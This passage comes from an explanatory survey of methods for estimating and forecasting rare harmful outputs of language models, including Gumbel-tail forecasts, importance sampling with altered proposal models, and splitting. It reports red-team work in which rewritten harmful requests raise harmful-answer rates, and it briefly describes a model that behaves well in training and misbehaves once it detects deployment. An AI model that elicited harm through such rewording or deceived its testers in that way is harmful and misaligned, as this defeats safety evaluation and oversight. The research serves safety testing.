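Forecasts can also help a safety team decide how to spend its testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that wants to find the query with the highest elicitation probability. It can have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries, or pay 10 to 100 times as much per query for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write fewer. At ten times the price, it might choose between 50,000 queries from Haiku and 5,000 from Sonnet. The team tests 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, then forecasts which option will produce the query with the higher elicitation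 probability.

Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. In many settings the two options led to similar results, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. This is encouraging, but Jones and colleagues do not give the score for always picking the same model in that subset, so the size of the improvement over that baseline is unclear.

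### How close the measurements come to harm

All of these scores compare a forecast with a measured quantity that often differs from the harm a developer cares about. The worst-query and aggregate-risk results in the misuse experiment use the probability that the model produces one fixed sentence. An answer that gives the same information in a different order does not count, so a model could have a tiny probability of producing the sentence and a much higher probability of revealing its content. The main experiment shows how well the method forecasts the probability of the sentence, but a developer would still need to work out how that relates to the probability of revealing the content. Angell and colleagues count this reliance on hand-crafted sentences as a limitation of the work.

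The key-word measure has a different limitation, in that a model that would almost always refuse can still score highly. The measure is the probability of the key word given that the model has already written the sentence up to that point, so it leaves out the chance that the model refuses. Jones and colleagues note that it applies to attackers who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The misuse results for behavior frequency, where the method beat its baseline by the widest margin, mostly use this measure.

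Sampling complete answers avoids both problems, but the test still relied on a key word to decide which answers were useful. For the multiple-choice tests, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

The queries are also artificial. For each topic in the main experiment, one model wrote all 100,000 queries from the same instructions. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, suggest that the pattern may therefore reflect differences in the harm elicited by prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation. If so, the slope of the line depends heavily on the source of the queries, and a developer would have to refit it for a different group of users.

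The largest deployment set without repeats had 90,000 queries, which is 900 times the smallest evaluation set and 90 times the largest. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, while the tests with 1,000 evaluation queries covered fewer than two. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation because the axes are logarithmic. But even on a logarithmic axis the distance is three times as long, so small departures from a straight line could grow larger.

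### Predicting risk on rewritten requests

Angell and colleagues ran a separate test with better measurements of harm but almost no extrapolation. They took 309 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had Grok-3 rewrite each one in 25 ways, giving 7,725 queries. For each query, they estimated the probability that a judge would rate a model's answer as harmful, using importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They then randomly assigned 30% of the queries to evaluation and 70% to deployment.

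Angell and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − s^n, where s is the share of evaluation queries at or below τ. The predictions closely followed the values in the deployment set at several thresholds. They show this agreement in a plot but give no average error.

The chance of a harmful answer varied enough between rewrites of the same request to make prediction necessary. For one request, the original wording had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, while the worst of its 25 rewrites had a 45% chance. In a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewrite.

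The test was much easier than forecasting a real deployment because the deployment set, with about 5,400 queries, was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, with about 2,300. The researchers used the measured distribution directly instead of fitting a Gumbel tail. This works while the threshold is within the range of the evaluation data. If the threshold is above the highest value in the evaluation set, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of queries.

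The random split also put rewrites of the same request in both the evaluation set and the deployment set. Of each request's 25 rewrites, on average seven or eight landed in the evaluation set, and the chance that all 25 landed in the deployment set was about 0.7^25, or 1 in 7,500. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests. A test on new requests would have to keep all the rewrites of a request in the same set.

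### Tests on newer models

The misuse experiment appears to have no published replication. Schwarzer and Niekum chose not to attempt one because it would have required releasing material that could help people do harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often artificial prompts cause extremely long answers from newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did not test the Gumbel-tail line, and they caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its more precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the forecast.

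Schwarzer and Niekum seem to have run the only direct test on newer models. They used toxic WildChat prompts, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. These were six versions of Qwen3 and five of Gemma 3, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

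These numbers come from a demanding setup. Each evaluation set had only 44 prompts, less than half the size of the smallest set in the Anthropic experiments, so the ten highest scores were nearly a quarter of the sample. The reported errors are also for each model's worst deployment size, so they are larger than the errors at a typical size. The behavior, an offensive first word, was also narrow.

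Schwarzer and Niekum found that the direction of the error changed with the number of test prompts. They ran the forecast on Qwen3-0.6B with a similar score, extrapolating tenfold each time. The average forecast was clearly too low with 1,000 test prompts, close to correct with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. The last result may be partly artificial, because the simulated deployment of 250,000 prompts drew repeatedly from a pool of about 121,000, which limited how high its worst value could be. The change between 1,000 and 5,000 prompts does not have this problem. Developers therefore cannot count on the tendency to overestimate in the Anthropic experiments as a safety margin with other queries and models.

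## How can a very small probability be measured for one query?

The Gumbel-tail forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query. A tester can calculate this probability exactly only when the behavior is one fixed text. Most harmful answers can be worded in too many ways to list them all and add up their probabilities, so a tester has to sample outputs and have a judge mark which ones show the behavior.

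Brute-force sampling draws k outputs from the model and takes the share that show the behavior. If the true probability is p, the typical relative error is

√((1 − p)/(kp)) ≈ 1/√(kp)

For 10% precision, the tester needs kp = 100, or about 100 outputs that show the behavior. If p is 0.0001, that takes a million outputs for one query and a billion for 1,000 such queries. If p is one in a billion, one query takes 100 billion outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, timed GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, on one graphics processor. It took 0.0046 seconds per output of ten tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 100 billion outputs take about 15 years.

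A looser target requires fewer outputs: the tester needs only about 3/p to estimate p to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. The main risk is seeing no failures at all, and the chance of that falls to 5% at 3/p outputs, as in the 3/m rule. That is 30,000 outputs when p is 0.0001, but 3 billion when p is one in a billion.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a proposal model, an altered version of the model that shows the behavior more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let P(o) be the original model's probability of giving output o to the query, and Q(o) the proposal model's. As before, B(o) is 1 for an output that shows the behavior and 0 for any other. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible outputs

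p = Σ P(o) × B(o)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(o) × [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o)

The second sum is an average over outputs from the proposal model, so the tester can estimate it by drawing k outputs from that model, adding up the importance weights, P(o)/Q(o), of those that show the behavior, counting the others as zero, and dividing the total by k. The expected value of this estimate is exactly p, as long as the proposal model can produce every output showing the behavior that the original model can.

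Suppose the behavior is inventing a source, sometimes a book and sometimes a court case. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that all outputs of the same kind have the same importance weight.

| Output | Original model | Proposal model | Importance weight | Expected count in 1,000 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented book | 0.00006 | 0.4 | 0.00015 | 400 | 0.06 |
| Invented court case | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |
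| No invented source | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not counted | 500 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct answer. The typical error is about 4%. Brute force would need about 6.7 million outputs to be as accurate.

The estimate has error because half of the outputs don't show the behavior and contribute nothing, and because the weights of the rest are unequal. An ideal proposal model would always invent a source, with books 60% of the time and court cases 40%, the same proportions as when the original model invents one. Every weight would then equal p, and a single output would give the exact answer. Building that model requires knowing in advance how the original model misbehaves, so testers have to approximate it.

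Approximation is hard because a language model's output contains many tokens, and the output's importance weight is the product of the probability ratios at every token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### Why a missed form of the behavior goes unnoticed

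Now suppose the tester builds the proposal model from examples of invented books. That model invents a book in half of its outputs but a court case in only 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain about 500 invented books, each with a weight of 0.00012, and most likely no invented court cases. The estimate is 0.00006, which is 40% too low.

Nothing in the sample reveals the error. The usual formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of about 0.000056 to 0.000064, which excludes the true value of 0.0001. Another common check, the effective sample size, falls when a few large weights dominate the total. Here the 500 weights are identical, so it is at its maximum. Repeating the procedure ten times would produce ten similar answers about 90% of the time.

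The method is still correct on average, but only because of rare, huge overestimates. About 1 in 100 samples of 1,000 outputs includes a court case, which has a weight of 4. That single output raises the estimate to about 0.004, or 40 times the true value. A tester who gets this result may well discard it as an outlier.

Mixing some of the original model into the proposal model gives every possible output some chance of appearing, but that chance may still be too small for a rare output to turn up in a sample of 1,000.

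Roughly e^D samples are enough, according to a theorem by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines. D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares the original model's outputs that show the behavior with the proposal model's outputs. To calculate D, one averages the logarithm of how much more probable each output is among those showing the behavior than under the proposal model, weighting each by how often the original model produces it. With far fewer than e^D samples, the estimate is likely to be too low.

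The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the divergence D. It is about 150 when D is 5, 22,000 when D is 10, and nearly 500 million when D is 20. The short formula gives too low a number when the proposal model fits most forms of the behavior well and one very badly. In the court-case example, D is about 4.3, so the formula gives 77 samples, but the tester would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one court case. The full theorem covers such cases with an extra term for the spread of the log ratios.

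In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of underestimate in a real model. They had a small story-writing model continue a prompt and counted a story as toxic if a classifier's score passed a cutoff. Two methods based on proposal models, including the one Angell and colleagues developed, gave estimates within 8% of a brute-force reference. The researchers then lowered the cutoff to include milder stories and reused the same samples. The true probability rose more than sixfold, and the two methods' estimates were about 60% too low.

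A developer could easily make the same mistake by tuning a proposal model on known examples and then using a judge with a broader definition of harm.

### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the harmful requests described earlier, using the 10,000 random outputs they had drawn for each request as the reference. That reference required more than 15 million outputs across 313 requests and five models, which shows why few evaluations routinely sample this much.

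For each model, they built several versions, altered to different degrees, that refuse less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful outputs but also makes the importance weights more unequal. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that best matched the original model's harmful outputs, then used that version for every request.

With 1,000 outputs per request from the proposal model, most estimates were close to the reference. The method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some probabilities near 1 in 10,000. A brute-force sample of 500 would contain a harmful answer to such a request about 5% of the time.

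They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as brute force at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behavior was rare.

The reference had only 10,000 outputs per request, so comparing it with a test of 500 to 1,000 outputs could not have shown more than a 10- to 20-fold reduction in the number of outputs needed. The reference is also imprecise for rare behavior. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

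More importantly, the comparison leaves out every request for which the reference outputs included no harmful answers. These make up 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, and brute force is least useful for them. For one such request, the method estimated a probability of about 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Either estimate could be right, or the proposal model could have missed the way the original model would comply. The 10,000 reference outputs are too few to show which explanation is correct.

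Liu and colleagues had less success when they retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using requests from three categories and 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. A single run of ordinary sampling with the same number of outputs would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%, so importance sampling gave no benefit here. One likely reason is that their proposal model produced harmful answers slightly less often than the original model in the first category and only about half as often in the second. This suggests that the setup was poorly tuned, and Liu and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. Still, the retest shows that the savings depend on finding a good proposal model, which a second team may not manage to do.

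Their alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, uses no proposal model. It generates many outputs in parallel from the original model, periodically copying the partial outputs that seem to be heading toward the behavior and dropping some of the others. Copies split the probability of the output they came from, so the estimate is still correct on average. Its errors in the three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. It was also much more accurate at the lowered toxicity cutoff, with errors of about 1% to 2% in the versions that used the model's internal activity to choose which outputs to copy. Its efficiency gains are modest, though. On a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as brute force.

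All of this requires access to the model's parameters (also called weights), because Angell and colleagues alter its internal computations. They also need the exact probabilities that both models assign to each output. A developer has this access to its own models, but an outside auditor who can only send queries does not. The tests cover only single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but they did not test either extension.

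### Reaching one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need some examples of the behavior to choose a proposal model, but these may be unavailable if the behavior is rare enough. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement with iterative unalignment, which trains the proposal model to increase a substitute score. This score is available for every output, including outputs without the behavior. When the behavior is producing a certain word, the score can be the average log probability of that word at each position. A penalty keeps the proposal model close to the original, and the training procedure strengthens it whenever the importance weights become too unequal.

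The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. In most of the events, a particular token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, and the rarest had probabilities near one in a billion. For these token events, they could calculate an accurate reference probability without generating billions of outputs. At each position in an ordinary output, they recorded the probability that the target token would come next, and added these up until the token appeared. Every output therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. About a million outputs were enough to estimate the rarest token probabilities to within roughly 1%.

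After training, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 outputs each were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability for a typical GPT-2 event with a probability between one in a billion and one in 10 million (an error of 1.17 powers of ten, averaged across events). A brute-force sample of 128 outputs would almost certainly contain no examples of such an event and give an estimate of zero.

Yang and colleagues chose this measure because the more common average squared error can give bad estimators good scores. An estimate of zero is off by only 100%, whereas an estimate ten times too high is off by 900%. In one of their tests, the event with the worst underestimates appeared to show the greatest improvement over brute force.

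The method saved the most compute on the rarest events. For 50-token outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to get the order of magnitude right 95% of the time, while brute force needed 92 million. Even counting the compute for training the proposal model, brute force used about 950 times as much compute as the method. For common events, training takes more compute than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in order, with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, the method used about 59 times as much compute as brute force. For events of that type, it began to use less compute than brute force at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

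Performance fell as the events became more complex. When three words could appear in any order, the proposal model had more forms to cover, and the largest saving was about 11-fold. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 on comparable ten-token events.

These tests also gave the method an almost ideal training score, but no such score exists for an AI agent deleting a customer's data. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and accepting that some outputs with this step will be harmless. This is somewhat less efficient, but it includes every route to the failure. Using a score that leaves out one route is much more dangerous, because training then makes that route rarer relative to the others. In a small test, they trained a proposal model toward one word but also counted alternative words, and the errors grew.

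### A reference of a billion responses

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of building proposal models against a much larger reference sample, which contains 50 million responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The responses came from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and were at most 50 tokens long. The benchmark has 21 tasks, each pairing one of the prompts with a behavior that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. The probabilities of these behaviors range from about 0.00001 to 0.1.

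A good method should produce the behavior often, in the same variety of forms as the original model, and with little compute. None of the tested methods both used little compute and stayed faithful to the original model. Instructing the model to show the behavior took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs and remained far from the original model's examples. Training on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but those examples first had to be collected by brute-force sampling. None of the more sophisticated training methods from earlier research was more efficient overall.

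The benchmark also included a version of Angell and colleagues' approach. This version raised the frequency of the behavior to the required 10% on 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the type of behavior than on its rarity. Across a larger set of 108 pairs of prompts and behaviors, the approach always worked for swearing and never for mentioning goblins. Angell and colleagues' good results on refusals therefore may not carry over to other kinds of failure.

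Xun and colleagues then used each proposal model to estimate the behavior's probability from 960 outputs. The best method was training on real examples with the largest budget. Its estimates were off by a factor of about four on average, or slightly over three when they blended the trained model with the original. The best instruction-based methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90.

The factor of four matters less once training is counted. Training took nearly 4 million model runs, about three quarters of which went to sampling the original model for examples of the behavior. Counting the examples in those samples would have given an error of under 20% even at a probability of 0.00001. In this range, a developer who has enough compute to train the best proposal model gets a better estimate by counting examples instead. Proposal models are most useful for much rarer behaviors, for which there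 are few or no real examples to train on.

The errors also followed the pattern Chatterjee and Diaconis predicted. Of the 4,968 proposal models that produced the behavior often enough, 1,394 needed fewer than the 960 outputs they were given, according to a version of the e^D formula. The median estimate from those 1,394 models was only about 7% too low. The other models' estimates were mostly too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of outputs the formula required.

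A developer can't use this formula to decide which estimates to trust, because it requires examples of the behavior from the original model. Xun and colleagues also measured the mismatch in the opposite direction, from the proposal model's outputs, and this measure tracked the errors nearly as well. But calculating it requires the behavior's true probability, which the developer is trying to find.

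More realistic behaviors were harder to reproduce. The researchers tested two that needed a language model as judge, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. One was the assistant claiming to have a physical body. Neither behavior was especially rare, at about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 1,200, but every method did worse than on the main tasks, partly because mismatches accumulate over a longer response. The methods that use less compute also remained far from the original on two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

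### Using the estimates in a forecast

A very low estimate from importance sampling is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for long answers and for behaviors with many forms. A high estimate is usually more informative, unless it depends on one or two outputs with huge weights. Testers can check a proposal model against brute-force sampling on queries where the behavior is fairly common, although the model may still miss forms that matter only on other queries. They can also build several proposal models in different ways. If one consistently gives a much higher estimate, the others have probably missed something.

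The effect on a Gumbel-tail forecast depends on which queries have the errors. In the earlier example, the top 1% of 1,000 test queries started at 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at 0.001, so the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 0.05. If importance sampling made both values four times too low, the forecast would fall to about 0.02. If it made only the higher value four times too low, the line would be much flatter and the forecast would fall to 0.002, less than a twentieth of the correct value. An error confined to the riskiest queries is plausible, because an unusual prompt may elicit forms of the behavior that a proposal model tuned on ordinary prompts rarely produces. The forecast uses only the highest values, so it is practical for a developer to check those queries by brute force. At a probability of 0.001, 10% precision takes about 100,000 outputs per query, or a million for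 ten queries.

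## How can rare failures be estimated across a whole population of queries?

A tester who fixes one query can measure how often its outputs go wrong. A developer also needs to know the failure rate when the query itself is random:

P = Pr[the model fails on x], with x drawn from a query distribution D

If the model always gives the same output to the same query, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, and P is the share of queries that fail. When P is one in 100 million, a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures 99.999% of the time. The tester has to estimate the rate of a failure that probably won't appear in an ordinary sample.

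### Searching inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model read a random string of tokens and output the token it scored highest. A "failure" occurred when the output was one particular token.

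The researchers wrote eight recipes for generating random inputs, such as English words drawn in proportion to their frequency, or strings of hexadecimal characters. They drew each token independently, so they could calculate the exact probability of any input. To find the true rate of each output token, they ran every model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe. They selected up to 256 target tokens per recipe with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be likely to find even the most common of these tokens.

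One family of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. The simpler version adjusts each position separately, favoring tokens that raise the target's score more on average. The other version takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both versions assume that a search can find inputs that trigger the behavior, and they give an estimate of zero if it finds none.

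The second family, activation extrapolation, does not need an input that triggers the behavior. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally, and the last set of them determines the output. Wu and Hilton recorded these final activations on 65,536 random inputs and split each set into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. They combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic sets of activations, and counted how many would produce the target token.

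Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is that high on one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the target's probability is one in 100 million. The 65,536 recorded inputs will include about six or seven with a high first part and as many with a high second part, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 successes in 4.3 billion combinations, which matches the true probability. But if the two parts always rise together, the true probability is one in 10,000, and the method still gives roughly one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton chose the split so that the parts were uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other at their extremes.

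As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table shows typical multiplicative errors, converted from their squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 4 | 6 | 7 |
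| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation at every model size. The random walk was the best method on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The improvement is modest, though, since guessing the same number for every token was already within a factor of 14. These scores include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

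Many more samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, and it never performed as well as importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits the method.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because search can fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so any search will estimate its probability as zero. Treating the code as random immediately gives a good estimate of one in 2^256. A model that behaves well in training and misbehaves only when it detects signs of deployment could present a similar problem, because testers may be unable to construct a convincing sign. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, lists this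 kind of deception among the dangers that such estimates might help reduce.

### Faster search and better-aimed tests

Later work made the random walk somewhat faster but did not show that it works on larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick check that discards unpromising changes before running the model on them. This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4%, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a model from 2019, the estimates from both the original and the faster method were far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with the same number of model runs, the walk rarely reached inputs that trigger the rarest tokens.

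Extrapolation without search has advanced mainly in networks much simpler than language models. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied basic networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm passes a statistical summary of the whole input distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running any individual inputs. With the same amount of computation, its squared error was sometimes over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. This result does not yet transfer to trained language models, which have much more structure.

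In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models and a more natural kind of failure, wrong answers to grade-school math problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by filling in different names and numbers. To filter out random slips, they had a model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong.

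The remaining failures clustered on a few values. In a juggling problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In another template, which gives a ratio of sugar to water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the water term was 1. Kim and colleagues used this clustering to find failures more efficiently with the cross-entropy method, which starts by sampling all versions equally and, over ten rounds, shifts toward the values that appeared in failures. They then reweighted the samples to estimate the failure rate under equal sampling.

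For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than equal sampling for the same precision. On all the other templates the reduction was 17-fold or less, and sometimes there was almost none. Large reductions are hard to get. If one value appears in 5% of problems and 80% of failures, the best possible reweighting of that value reduces the number of problems needed by a factor of only about 2.5, because the other 20% of failures could be anywhere in the remaining 95% of problems. If the value accounts for 98% of failures, the factor rises to nearly eight.

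The more precise estimates showed differences between models that would score equally well on a standard benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed about once in 3,900 problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about once in 1,600, although both were over 99.9% accurate.

However, the cross-entropy method can only shift sampling toward failures that have already appeared in its samples, so a round with no failures leaves the sampling unchanged. For pairs of models and templates that produced no failures, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit of about five per million, based on the number of failure-free trials. Estimating the rate of a failure that never appears in an ordinary sample requires some way to recognize queries that come close to causing it.

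### Splitting a rare event into steps

Engineers estimate the probability of rare accidents by splitting the accident into less rare steps, each contained in the one before. If a tenth of queries reach the first step, a tenth of those reach the second, and a tenth of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The tester never has to measure 0.001 directly, only three probabilities of about 0.1.

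Suppose the failure is an extremely long answer. The tester draws 1,000 random queries and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these 100 answers sets the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 queries until there are again 1,000, accepting a change only if the new answer is still above the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the queries in the same relative proportions as in the original distribution. The tester again keeps the 100 with the longest answers, sets a higher threshold from them, and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the answers are long enough to count as failures.

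At best, each step adds a random error of about 9.5%, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability in six steps gives a total error of about 23%. This takes 5,500 queries if each step after the first reuses its 100 starting queries. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million queries for the same precision. The real error is larger because many later queries descend from the same few starting points and resemble one another.

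*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models, changing the activations instead of the input text. The score at each step was the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. The paper compared the methods' uncorrected estimates. Input search often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average, but their errors varied more from token to token.

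The ranking of methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalized each kind of error. Recombination scored best when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The true values are also uncertain at such low probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. The activations that splitting finds may also not correspond to any text that a user could type.

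### Overlong answers from current models

Eshra and colleagues extended splitting to full-size models with RARETRAP, which requires only sending queries and reading answers. They tested ten open models for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that were almost entirely repetition. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong answers.

Splitting requires a query distribution in which queries can be changed slightly. RARETRAP begins with 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence.

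The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort shows how the steps combine. A tenth of the initial prompts produced answers of at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

The run took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of ordinary samples would contain about one overlong answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated rate of overlong answers was 1.3%, from 1,900 evaluations. Splitting helped less here, since the same number of ordinary samples would contain about 25 overlong answers and give an error of about 20%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

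Eshra and colleagues state that RARETRAP can estimate these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, a figure that applies only to common failures. The procedure starts with 200 prompts, and if at least 20 of them fail, it stops and estimates the probability by counting the failures. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, produced an overlong answer to all 200 prompts. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

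The researchers compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. In every setting, its average estimate fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claims about accuracy at probabilities too low to check this way. They also warn that ties, such as many answers of exactly the same length, can bias the result.

### Failures without a scale

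Splitting suits length and repetition because both vary by degree. An 8,000-token answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than an 800-token answer is, so a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a sensible place to look for 20,000. Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviors are yes-or-no, such as whether an agent tries to hack a website. If 1,000 queries all produce "no", there is no top tenth to keep, and splitting is no better than ordinary sampling.

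A tester can look for a substitute score, such as a judge's rating of how suspicious each answer seems or a signal in the model's activations. Like the scores used to train proposal models, the substitute has to cover every route to the failure, because splitting discards most queries on low-scoring routes.

Liu and colleagues split partial answers to a single query and prove that their estimate is correct on average whatever score guides the splitting. But with a poor score, most runs may give estimates that are too low, with rare, very high ones bringing up the average. Xun and colleagues' benchmark excludes methods that need graded scores, partly because someone has to design a suitable score for each behavior.

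### A rate for a model and its queries

Even a perfectly accurate method gives a rate for one model on one query distribution, and the same model can have a very different rate on another. Eshra and colleagues show this by changing the surrogate that supplies the tokens. In the table, "own" means the tested model was its own surrogate.

| Model | Behavior | Rate with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate | Rate with another surrogate |
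|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Overlong answer | 1.8% | 31% (own) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Overlong answer | 0.9% | 55% (own) |
| Mistral-7B | Overlong answer | 9.0% | 1.9% (own) |
| Qwen3-14B | Overlong answer | 0.39% | 0.33% (own) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Repetition | 5.7% | 0.61% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

All of these prompts are artificial strings of 40 tokens, yet the rate changes by a factor of up to about 60. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are controlled reference measures and do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. They recommend using the same surrogate for every model so that the comparison is fair, but the choice of surrogate also affects the comparison. The last two models in the table repeat themselves about equally often with one surrogate, while the Nemotron model does so seven times as often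 as the Qwen model with the other.

In the Claude results, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which shows how far such prompts can be from normal use. The estimate of 1 in 3,000 therefore applies to the model and its filter together, on prompts that the filter mostly blocked.

Even with more natural queries, the estimated failure rate depends on how often each query is assumed to occur. Kim and colleagues gave every version of a math problem the same probability, but real users would not ask every version equally often. In the juggling problem, if users asked about the fraction 2/7 twice as often as it comes up in the template, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate would rise by about 80%.

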